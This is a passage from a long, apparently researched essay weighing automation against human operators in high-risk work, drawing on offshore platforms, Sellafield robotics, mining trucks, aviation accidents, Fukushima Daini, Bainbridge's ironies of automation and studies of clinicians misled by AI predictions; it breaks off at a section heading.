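Operators can reply that crews don't have to fly. Many use boats, or ships that have a wave-compensating gangway and room for crews to sleep. Vinnem considers ship transfers to offshore wind turbines much less hazardous than helicopter flights, especially because the transfers need calm weather. That's plausible, but Pat-El and colleagues warn that people can fall from a gangway or get trapped against the platform, and that scarce failure data make the risk hard to calculate.

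Operators can also design platforms to need less maintenance. Ramboll recommends durable materials and modules that a crew can replace whole instead of repairing on the platform. Leaving out equipment also reduces the work, since every item needs inspection, but some of that equipment protects people, so crews may make fewer visits with less protection on each one. Most of the simpler platforms, for example, have no fire-water system of their own, and a visiting crew has hand-held extinguishers for small fires and must get away quickly from large ones.

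### Robots in nuclear clean-up

In nuclear decommissioning, workers receive a higher radiation dose the longer they spend near the source, so working from a distance reduces their exposure. The UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) wants to halve the decommissioning activities that people carry out in hazardous environments by 2030. Under this plan, workers would move to less hazardous jobs, including controlling robots and drones, according to *Innovative use of robots and unmanned aerial vehicles at Sellafield* (2023), a web page by the UK nuclear regulator, ONR.

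Much of the work concerns gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling radioactive material. Workers in protective equipment used to cut up old ones by hand. *Sellafield pioneers safer smarter flat pack approach* describes how a team at the Sellafield site used robotics and lasers to cut up and pack one entirely by remote control. *RrOBO world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean up* covers a separate trial, in which engineers steered a robot arm inside two gloveboxes while experienced operators gave them feedback. The arm replaced hands inside the gloveboxes, but people still chose each task. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes four-legged robots that map and inspect areas where the company doesn't want people to be.

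Demonstrations like these are easier to find than dose or injury figures from before and after robots were introduced. The NDA's target doesn't provide those figures, because it counts activities. A site could meet it by automating many brief, low-dose jobs while people kept doing the few that expose them most. The case that robots reduce exposure is still very strong where a robot replaces a person in a radioactive room, but the size of the reduction is unclear.

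### Losing touch with the site

People who leave a site can no longer hear, smell or feel what is happening there. A driver can feel the tyres begin to slip on a wet ramp, but a controller depends on someone in the pit to report it. Ten of the 53 truck incidents in Western Australia involved lost traction on wet roads. Some of the simplest offshore platforms have gas detectors only when visitors bring them, so a small leak that a resident might have heard or smelled could go unnoticed.

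Better instruments can replace some of what people sense on site. In trials with a remotely controlled bulldozer, picture quality affected performance most, and simulating the machine's motion did not improve it. *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* reports that a robot took contamination swabs while giving its operator a sense of touch. In both cases the tasks were planned and the designers knew which sensations mattered. The results are weaker evidence that instruments would detect an odd smell or noise that nobody thought to measure.

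Communication links also fail. Designers usually make a machine stop when it loses contact, which is sensible for a truck on a mine road, but somebody may then have to go and fetch it. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two driverless trucks that stopped when a communications trailer failed. Two workers went to drive them away by hand. Their colleagues deactivated nearby vehicles in the control system, which removed the protective zone holding the trucks in place, and the trucks drove off as the workers tried to board.

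After the trailer failed, the trucks behaved as designed, stopping when they lost contact and resuming work once the protective zone was gone. WorkSafe WA (2025) recommended making networks robust, making it easy to recognise when a truck is safe to approach, and considering remote control for moving stranded trucks. Remote control would keep the workers away altogether, provided that it doesn't depend on the network that has just failed. When machines are unreliable, people have to keep returning to the hazard. This also happens offshore, where a local shutdown can require a visit to reset the system, although some of the simplest platforms allow a remote reset under camera surveillance.

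Remote staff also need the means to use the authority they keep. Gunhild Sætren, a Norwegian safety researcher, says in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* that control requires real authority, awareness of the situation, time and a genuine ability to intervene. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite observations of mine controllers who worked up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break because nobody could replace them. Besides the problems of monitoring automation, staff in that position may have little time to make judgements.

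### Harm beyond the workforce

Counting exposed hours measures only the danger to workers. A blowout on an empty platform kills no crew but can still pollute the sea. Vinnem reports that events that could lead to a major accident, such as gas leaks, still occur about three times a month in Norway, although the last major accident with deaths there was in 1985. An operator that removes a crew has to show separately that leaks won't become more frequent or take longer to stop.

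Operators can reasonably reply that simple platforms have little or no processing equipment, so there is less to leak, and that the host can close the wells remotely. People also cause some leaks when they open equipment for maintenance. The reply is weaker for a large platform full of pumps and compressors, where a crew might find and isolate a leak before it grows.

At Sellafield, measures that protect workers more often protect the public too. The robot arm kept the glovebox sealed throughout its trial, and ONR supports robotics partly because it could help reduce the site's hazards faster. Radioactive material in ageing buildings endangers people outside the site for as long as it stays there, so a remote method that removes it sooner could benefit them as well as the workers, provided it contains the material at least as well as the manual method did.

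## The case for keeping people: judgement in situations nobody planned for

Both arguments for removal are strongest where somebody has already worked out what can go wrong, as engineers have for emergency shutdown systems. The main argument for keeping people concerns situations that nobody anticipated. Its supporters think such situations will keep arising in high-risk industries, and that people can often make sense of them when a machine built for a defined task can't. They also think people prevent problems so routinely that this barely appears in accident records.

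### Antonsen's three kinds of intelligence

Antonsen divides intelligence into three kinds. The first is the narrow kind that machines already have, such as a computer's ability to simulate huge numbers of chess positions, which he calls a fantastic skill.

Physical intelligence comes from practising with the body, as in sport or a craft. Robots that can run over rough ground or ride a bicycle have existed for more than a decade. Antonsen guesses that each took years and millions of dollars to develop, whereas a six-year-old learns to cycle in a day or two. The range of things a person can do in the physical world, including improvising with whatever tools are at hand, is what matters for safety.

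The third kind is common sense, or general judgement, which for Antonsen includes understanding cause and effect. A statistical model can predict rain from clouds without any concept of a cloud. Similarly, he argues, a model can rank possible actions by how severe somebody has labelled their consequences without understanding accidents or death. He sees the human contribution to safety as making sense of the unfamiliar, and he expects this to be one of the last things that machines take over.

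Some parts of this sociologist's sketch of intelligence matter more than others. A machine probably doesn't need to understand death to keep an aircraft in the air, but it must be able to act sensibly in situations unlike any its designers had in mind. On this point, Antonsen makes a more practical argument about data.

A learning system gets its skill from examples that people have selected and labelled. Antonsen describes a 2016 project to recognise criminals from photographs. The developers used police photographs for the criminals and ordinary, happier pictures for everyone else, and the program in effect learned to detect smiles. Something similar could happen in a control room. A log might record that an operator kept a pump running against instructions, but not that the operator could hear the other pump failing. A program trained on that log would learn from the choice without the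 circumstances that justified it. There would also be very few logs of rare emergencies.

One objection is that people lack examples too, since no pilot has practised for an event that nobody foresaw. The reply has to be that people need fewer examples, because they can reason from how a system works, try something small and watch what happens. Supporting that reply requires evidence of what people actually do in emergencies.

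### Epistemic accidents

Antonsen doubts that engineers can make up for the data shortage by simulating millions of emergencies. He takes his reason from another sociologist, John Downer, who uses the term "epistemic accident" (epistemic means "to do with knowledge") for an accident that happens because a belief behind the design was wrong, although the engineers had good reasons to hold it. Every test, including a simulation, depends on a judgement about which features of the real world to reproduce. If the testers leave out something important because they don't know it is important, passing the test won't reveal the mistake.

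Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore off a Boeing 737 flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft, killing her.

Boeing had expected the fuselage to survive a crack. Metal straps in the skin were supposed to stop the crack after a short distance and turn it sideways, so that a small flap would open and let the air out safely. Boeing had also pressurised a test section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it planned for the aircraft, but that section had never gone through years of corrosion and failing glue. This 737 had spent 19 years making short flights through warm, salty air. The glue between overlapping skin panels had failed, which put extra load on the rivets, and tiny cracks had grown around many rivet holes in the same row. When the cracks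 joined up, the tear ran straight past the straps.

How surprising this should have been is debatable. US investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage, and Boeing had warned airlines about the glue years earlier. Engineers therefore knew about some of the contributing factors, but they seem not to have understood that many small cracks together could defeat a safeguard designed to stop one large crack.

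The pilots had no checklist for an aircraft without a roof. They slowed down in steps, found that the aircraft became harder to control below about 170 knots, and landed at roughly that speed with the wing flaps less extended than usual. The other 94 people on board survived. The pilots could find a workable speed by trying, without needing to know about glue or rivets.

Downer's argument applies to software as well as to aluminium, and Antonsen thinks learning systems make the problem worse because they acquire their own assumptions, which nobody wrote down. But the argument also applies to the manuals and training that pilots rely on. It is a good reason to expect surprises, though it doesn't show how often people cope with them.

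### What safety records leave out

Holbrook and colleagues, in their 2019 study for NASA, looked for records of disturbances that don't appear in accident reports because people stopped them. They begin with the statistician Abraham Wald, who advised the Allies on aircraft armour in the Second World War. Planners wanted to reinforce the areas where returning planes had the most bullet holes, but Wald told them to reinforce the areas without any, since planes hit there hadn't come back. Civil aviation has the opposite gap, because investigators study the few crashes in great detail but rarely examine the millions of safe flights.

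The team found this gap in staff reporting forms. NASA's confidential reporting scheme has 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for the main problem, but only four for how an air traffic controller responded. Twelve experienced tower controllers suggested 16 more response categories. They saw dealing with disruption as "what they get paid to do". All twelve had filed incident reports, but none had ever concentrated on what went well.

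Holbrook and colleagues also interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe an unexpected event. Much of what the pilots described was undramatic, such as working out in advance what would make them switch to another airport, listening to other crews on the radio for signs of trouble, or delaying a decision until they knew more. Pilots also described warning the aircraft behind about a bird strike, which did not benefit their own flight.

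Because people misremember, the researchers also looked for traces of this behaviour in flight data. They trained a machine-learning program on a sample of 1,000 flights, half of which were flying too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down. The program learned to recognise conditions that tended to come before the excess speed. The researchers then searched the 500 flights that were not too fast for cases where those conditions appeared and then faded. In one flight they faded after the pilot selected a lower speed, and in another after the pilot slowed the descent.

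This is good evidence that safety data have a gap, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents people prevent. The pilot who selected a lower speed may also have selected the high one, and flight recorder data can't show why. Ten of the twelve controllers estimated that they showed resilience at least once every time they sat down to work, but the researchers had just given them a presentation on what resilience was. Holbrook and colleagues wanted to know whether such behaviour could be studied, and didn't try to count averted accidents.

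An earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports bears on Antonsen's argument. It found that only 12.4% fully kept to the heights and routes in the published arrival procedures. Some crews may have been avoiding storms and others may have been imprecise, so the figure doesn't prove that the deviations were wise. But it suggests that a machine built to follow the published procedures would be doing a different job from the one pilots and controllers do now.

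### The 157,000 interventions

By far the most widely repeated claim from this line of research is that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every time human error contributes to an accident. The claim appears in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by a NASA team in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union.

Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, sets out the calculation and calls it "a thought experiment". It has three inputs:

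- Jets made 244 million departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents, or one for about every 629,000 flights. Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, defines an accident here as one that destroys the aircraft or kills someone.
- Pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights, which makes about 48.8 million flights.
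- Human error plays a part in 80% of accidents, which makes about 310 accidents.

Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives a little over 157,000. The same result comes from multiplying 629,000 by 0.2 and dividing by 0.8.

The arithmetic is right, but the ratio compares accidents with flights on which something broke and the crew dealt with it. Most of those flights would presumably have landed safely even if the crew had done much less. A managed malfunction may be as minor as a faulty instrument with two working backups. Nobody has counted the malfunctions that would otherwise have ended in an accident, which a like-for-like comparison would require.

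It is also unclear what the 20% measures. The figure comes from a report by PARC/CAST (2013), a joint working group on automation in the cockpit. Holbrook describes it as the share of flights on which pilots intervene, but NASA slides that cite the same report describe it as the share on which malfunctions occur. The ratio also depends on the estimate for human error. Using the lower estimate of 70% instead of 80% would raise the ratio to about 180,000, because the same number of interventions would be compared with fewer errors.

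The British pilots' union, BALPA, thinks the true ratio is higher, since the calculation includes only malfunctions. Pilots do also deal with storms and traffic, but counting more interventions would still not show how many of them made a difference. Both unions also have an interest in the answer, and ALPA published the article with an appeal for its campaign against reducing the number of pilots in the cockpit. That is a reason to check the figure, though it came from NASA researchers, whose own jobs are not at stake.

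Suppose an automated system replaced the pilots and prevented all 310 accidents that involved human error. This assumption is generous, since some of the errors were probably not the pilots' own. The system would also have to handle the 48.8 million flights with a malfunction. If one in 157,000 of those flights ended in an accident that pilots would have prevented, the benefit would be gone. The system would therefore have to match the pilots on 99.9994% of them, which could be extremely hard or fairly easy, depending on how many of the malfunctions are dangerous.

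### Accidents that could have been worse

Counting interventions reveals little about what pilots do in them. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) instead examines individual emergencies. It reviews 92 publications and analyses 14 accidents, including Aloha 243, in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded the study at the University of Michigan, but the findings aren't FAA policy.

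Sarter and colleagues use an established division of human performance into skill, rules and knowledge. A pilot who makes a routine landing relies on practised skill. A pilot who recognises an engine fire and runs the right checklist relies on rules. When no rule fits, the pilot has to work out an answer from knowledge of how the aircraft behaves, often by trial and error. Sarter and colleagues conclude that pilots contribute at all three levels, and that an important part of working with rules is noticing when a checklist doesn't suit the circumstances. US regulations already let a captain depart from prescribed procedures in an emergency as far as safety requires.

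In 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered losing all three so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it. The crew, helped by a training pilot travelling as a passenger, steered by giving the two remaining engines different amounts of power. The aircraft broke up and burned as it landed at Sioux City, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived. When other DC-10 pilots tried this in a simulator, they couldn't control the aircraft precisely. Investigators concluded that pilots could not be trained for the manoeuvre and that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations.

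NASA engineers later wrote software that steers an aircraft with engine power alone, and in 1995 it landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor. So a computer could do the flying, possibly better than a person, once people understood the problem. In 1989 nobody had programmed a computer for that problem, and the crew had to solve it within minutes. If this is typical, the human advantage is greatest the first time a problem occurs and shrinks as engineers learn from it.

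### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board had just left Singapore for Sydney when a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments tore through the wing, cutting wires and fuel lines. The aircraft's monitoring system showed dozens of fault messages, many with their own checklists, and the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them.

The crew followed checklists for many of their actions, but the pilots made some of the most important decisions themselves. The first was whether to land at once. The aircraft was damaged and leaking fuel, which was a reason to return quickly, but it was still controllable and the crew didn't yet know what worked. They chose to circle near Singapore until they had a better idea of its condition. A fire in the wing could have made this the wrong choice, and the pilots had to judge for themselves, without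 a checklist, whether that risk was greater than the risk of landing at once.

Later, several messages instructed the crew to move fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance. The monitoring system had detected the imbalance correctly, but the pilots suspected that the fragments had damaged the fuel system, and following the instruction might have sent good fuel into a leaking tank. They decided not to transfer any more. It is easy to write a checklist for one fault as if everything else were intact, but on this flight much else was damaged.

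The landing-distance program also failed to produce an answer at first. The crew reconsidered their inputs, removed penalties that applied only to a wet runway, and got a result that left about 100 metres of runway to spare. Before committing to the approach, they tested how the aircraft handled at landing speed.

The danger continued on the ground. One engine would not shut down, the brakes were very hot, and fuel was leaking nearby. An evacuation down the slides would have got people out quickly, but it would have risked injuries and put passengers near the fuel and the running engine. The crew kept everyone on board while firefighters covered the fuel with foam. The passengers then left by stairs, and nobody was hurt.

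This fits Antonsen's description of common sense very well. The pilots had to understand how the faults were connected, and to doubt some instructions because of what had caused them. But the circumstances were favourable. The aircraft needed two pilots and had five in the cockpit, because two were there for a check flight and one as relief. The weather was good, and the crew had fuel and time to think. The flight computers kept the aircraft stable throughout, so the crew could concentrate on everything else.

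### Fukushima Daini

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about 12 kilometres to the south. Its reactors had shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the flood had disabled the seawater pumps that carried this heat away from three of them.

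Operators used existing emergency procedures to keep the fuel covered with water from another source. This gave them time, but pressure in the reactor buildings kept rising. Although one outside power line had survived, its electricity did not reach the damaged pumps, and operators had no procedure for getting it there across a site full of debris.

The superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, first needed people to inspect the pumps. Aftershocks were continuing and another tsunami was possible, so he wrote the times and sizes of the aftershocks on a whiteboard to help his staff judge whether the danger was falling. After the inspection, he had to decide which pumps to repair, where to find replacement motors and which way to run the cables. About 200 people then laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable, largely by hand, in little more than a day. Partway through, engineers noticed that pressure was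 rising fastest at unit 1, so Masuda changed the order of work to connect it before unit 2. The staff restored cooling to the last of the three reactors that had lost it on 14 March, and by the next morning all four reactors were stable and cold.

Most of this work needed physical labour as well as judgement. A crew in a distant control room could have changed the priorities but couldn't have dragged cables into place. Daini therefore supports keeping capable people within reach of a plant, even though the work exposed them to the dangers that automation is supposed to spare them. It gives less support to having people make routine control decisions, which had little to do with the recovery.

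Staff at Daiichi improvised too. They collected car batteries to power their instruments and used fire engines to pump water into the reactors, but three reactors still melted down. Daiichi had lost almost all its electricity, while Daini still had one power line. That probably explains more of the difference in outcome than any gap in skill between the two teams.

### Selected rescues and failed ones

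Famous rescues are a poor guide to how often people succeed, because they are famous for succeeding. Sarter and colleagues chose their 14 accidents because the crews had done well. That is a sensible way to learn what good judgement looks like, but it can't provide a success rate.

Researchers who compared accidents that began in similar ways but ended differently attributed part of the difference to the crews, particularly to whether the pilots stayed calm or were startled. In one accident they discuss, TransAsia flight 235 lost power in one of its two engines just after leaving Taipei in 2015. The captain shut down the engine that still worked, and 43 people died. Pilots train for the loss of an engine, so this wasn't a new problem. In 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 failed to understand what was happening to an aircraft that could still fly.

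Unfamiliar situations can also mislead whole teams. At Daiichi, managers believed for hours that an emergency cooling system at unit 1 was working when it had largely stopped. Their mistake was one of general judgement in Antonsen's sense. They had very few working instruments, which makes the mistake easier to understand, but general judgement is supposed to cope with incomplete information.

Defenders of human judgement can rightly reply that a crew's failure in a strange situation doesn't show that a machine would have handled it. The machine might have had no response, or might have continued with the wrong one. But the same standard applies to the rescues. Someone who credits the crew of Qantas 32 with saving 469 lives has to consider what a well-designed automatic system would have done. Some of the crew's decisions, such as testing the controls before landing, would be fairly easy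 to program now that engineers know about them.

They can also point out that airline accidents are so rare that pilots could outweigh all the accidents they contribute to by preventing a small number of others. If pilots prevented an accident on one in 50,000 of the flights with a malfunction, that would be about 980 accidents over the ten years in Holbrook's calculation, about three times the 310 that involved human error. The rate of one in 50,000 is an assumption, but not an extravagant one.

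Some of the missing data may soon be available. American Airlines and Southwest Airlines have dedicated teams that collect information from their pilots, according to Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university in the US. The university's researchers are building a large language model to search accident reports for evidence of resilient performance. These projects should produce far more examples than the 14 accidents or 21 interviews. For each example, researchers will still need to estimate what would have happened if the crew had done nothing, or if a machine had been in charge. They could do part of this by replaying the malfunctions in a simulator without the crew's intervention, although the simulator could reproduce only the kinds of damage that its designers had thought of.

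## The case for judging people and machines as one system

Pilots and automation work together on a real flight, but replaying an emergency without its crew treats them as alternatives. The flight computers on Qantas 32 kept the aircraft steady while the pilots thought, and Waymo's remote staff help its cars through confusing situations. It's hard to say how much the people and the machines each contributed to either result. Some safety researchers conclude that it's a mistake to ask which is better. They argue that automating one task changes the others, so nobody can predict how an operation will perform by testing its people and its machines separately.

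Judging people and machines as one system can support keeping people, but it could also show that a company has left someone in the control room with a job nobody can do, which would count against keeping them there.

### Criticism of the Fitts list

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticized the practice of dividing work by comparing abilities. MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the Fitts list and its descendants. Dekker and Woods object that such lists are based on the idea of substitution, that a machine can take over a task and leave everything else unchanged. They argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would ask how people and automation can work well together rather than who does what.

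Suppose a control room operator adjusts a valve by hand every few minutes to keep a temperature steady. Under the Fitts list, this routine work would go to a machine, which would probably do it better. But the operator also learns from the adjustments how the plant is behaving that day, for instance that it is responding more slowly than usual. Once the valve is automated, the operator still has to diagnose faults but has less information, so diagnosis becomes harder.

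The psychologist James Reason described a different problem in 1987, which de Winter and Dodou discuss in their defence of the list. If engineers can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and if they can't, the task needs a person's flexibility. Under that rule, people's share of the work shrinks as engineers get better at describing tasks, and people are left with whatever engineers haven't managed to describe. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with judgement and improvisation, which its authors did not think anyone could describe mechanically. That is a fair answer to the charge that the list treats people as inferior machines, but it doesn't address the objection that the remaining tasks change.

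The French industrial safety institute ICSI reached a similar view when it considered how people might contribute to safety between 2030 and 2040. Its *Bringing together humanity and technology in context* describes a human-centred way of thinking, which stresses empathy, sense-making and judgement, and a technology-centred one, which stresses computing power and speed. It finds that neither fits real situations, because people and digital systems depend on each other in more ways than through a control screen, and because both belong to a particular organisation and culture. This criticism partly applies to how Antonsen frames his question too, since he weighs the general capabilities of people against the narrow capabilities of AI.

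Still, an engineer has to decide whether to automate the valve. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories about cooperation between people and machines give no explicit answer and are hardly testable. They cite Lintern, who thinks engineers won't listen to anyone who refuses to discuss function allocation. According to a 1997 review they also cite, practitioners still used the Fitts list or a variant more than any other technique.

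A reasonable compromise is to treat the list as a first screen. In 1971, the human factors researcher David Meister called it "a useful starting point (but only that)". It can rule out some bad designs, such as one that needs a person to close a valve within a fifth of a second, but it can't show that the remaining tasks together make a job a person can do well.

Fitts later called his list "trivial and somewhat misleading". But the original 1951 report, which people cite far more often than they read, already contained much of the criticism of the list. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down. It also warned that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand.

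### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known version of this warning came three decades later from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer can automate only the tasks he or she understands well enough, so the operator keeps the rest, whether or not those tasks make a sensible job. Automation takes away the easy parts of the work and can make the difficult parts harder.

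The operator's remaining job is usually to stand by and take over when needed, which requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too much and sends it swinging around the target. These skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may now control the plant like a beginner. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs to be more skilled than usual.

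Knowledge fades in much the same way. Bainbridge argues that operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they remember best what they use often. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Most of the operators with that manual experience will have retired by now.

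Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A standby operator who has to act quickly has no time for this and must decide with very little information.

Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

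The most awkward part of the job is checking the computer's decisions. If a company installed the computer because people's judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear how a person can tell which of its decisions to accept. The computer may also weigh more factors, and more quickly, than anyone could follow. Bainbridge calls this kind of checking "an impossible task".

Her short paper combines other people's experiments with her own reasoning, and some of its claims are probably too strong. The half-hour limit comes from studies published in 1950, and a control room usually has more going on than a laboratory display. She accepts that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. The problem is worst where automation rarely fails, so she thinks the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training.

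The experiments she reviews also include some evidence in favor of automation. In one, by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when the difficulty came from conditions outside the aircraft. They planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, and the researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think. Something similar happened on Qantas 32, but this benefit depends on the automation continuing to work during the emergency.

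### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at about 35,000 feet, giving the crew control just as the emergency began. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit.

Until then the pilots had mostly been monitoring. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this one did. An alarm sounded, and one of the co-pilots took the controls within seconds. Nobody had dozed off or missed the signal. But the autopilot had been making all the small corrections during the long, uneventful cruise, so the pilots had no recent feel for how the aircraft handled at that height.

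The crew then failed to work out what the aircraft was doing. Without trustworthy speed readings, the flight controls had switched to a mode that lacked the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. Reliable speed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the crew faced the much more serious problem of the stall.

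Lowering the nose early enough would have ended the stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computer rejected it as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to make sense of the situation from the beginning. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

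French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. The procedure for the original fault essentially told pilots to hold a set nose angle and engine power. Flying steadily for about a minute would very likely have been enough.

The accident supports Bainbridge's points about skill and awareness more than the one about vigilance. It also can't show that late takeovers usually fail. The investigators studied 13 other cases in which aircraft of the same family lost reliable speed readings while cruising, and those crews, who had also been monitoring an autopilot, kept control.

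### Evidence of skill loss

It is hard to measure how quickly standby operators lose their skill, because the emergencies that would reveal it are rare. Medicine has better data. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen, and the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomised trials have consistently found higher detection rates when doctors use this software.

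The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. An analysis that allowed for other differences between the examinations also linked exposure to AI with lower detection.

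The software may not have caused the whole fall. Nobody assigned the examinations at random, so differences in the patients or the season might have contributed. Three months also seems a very short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the computer to mark something. A habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but the difference hardly matters to a patient whose adenoma the doctor missed.

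Some evidence points in the other direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI detection later did better on quality measures than trainees who learned without it. Perhaps the software taught them what to look for. But the study covered only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced this difference.

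A doctor doing a colonoscopy steers the instrument and watches the screen throughout, with or without AI. If detection can suffer even when the doctor stays this busy, a control-room operator who does almost nothing for weeks might lose more skill. That is a guess, because colonoscopy tests the ability to spot something small on a screen, and taking control of a plant also requires other skills.

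### What happened when nurses saw wrong predictions

Skill loss is a problem when the machine stops, but a machine that keeps running and gives a wrong answer may be harder to deal with, because the person gets no signal to take over. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested this with nurses in a 2025 experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Woods had earlier criticised the Fitts list with Dekker.

They describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated, from 1 to 10, how concerned they were about the patient. High concern for patients who were about to have an emergency, and low concern for the others, counted as good performance. The participants worked under four conditions:

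- They had no help from AI.
- They saw the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.
- They saw the patient's vital signs with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data.
- They saw both the prediction and the annotations.

The nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to a prediction made no significant difference.

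A result can be more than 100% worse because the percentages compare each change with how well the nurses told the two groups of patients apart without AI. Suppose they had rated emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4, a gap of 3 points. A result 110% worse would mean that a misleading prediction shifted their ratings by 3.3 points in the wrong direction, more than the whole gap. When the AI's predictions were misleading, the nurses in the experiment consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

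The algorithm had trouble with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, but nurses working with it made the same mistakes it did. A designer who tested each separately would miss this and conclude that the nurse would catch the computer's mistakes. Follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the predictions changed how they thought about the patient. Morey and colleagues don't think the participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

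Calculations of a human backup's value often assume that the person's misses are unrelated to the machine's, which can make the backup look more useful than it is. Suppose a machine and a person each miss 10% of emergencies. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But if the person tends to believe the machine, both could miss almost 10%, and the backup would add very little.

The average result can also be falsely reassuring. If good predictions improve nurses' performance by 60% and misleading ones reduce it by 108% (the middle of each range), a tool that misleads nurses about one patient in five would still improve their performance by about 26% on average. A hospital might accept this for minor decisions, but in a high-risk industry the cases where the tool misleads people could include a major accident.

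Nearly all the participants in the experiment were students, and they judged old cases instead of patients in front of them. The worst figures come from the most misleading predictions, so they don't show how often a tool would do this much harm on a ward. Morey and colleagues say other studies have found that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake, which makes the use of students less of a weakness. They developed the testing method they recommend and are building software for it, so they have an interest in its success.

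*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people, AI and the two together across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), although they usually did better than people without AI. The losses appeared in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of text. The combination outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, and did worse when it was the AI.

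One likely reason is that a person who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while a less skilled person overrules it at the wrong times. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they involved older AI systems, and few resembled a control room. But the results are a problem for anyone who wants a standby operator. Companies automate a task because the machine is better at it, and in such cases, adding a person tended to make decisions worse.

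### The standby operator in practice

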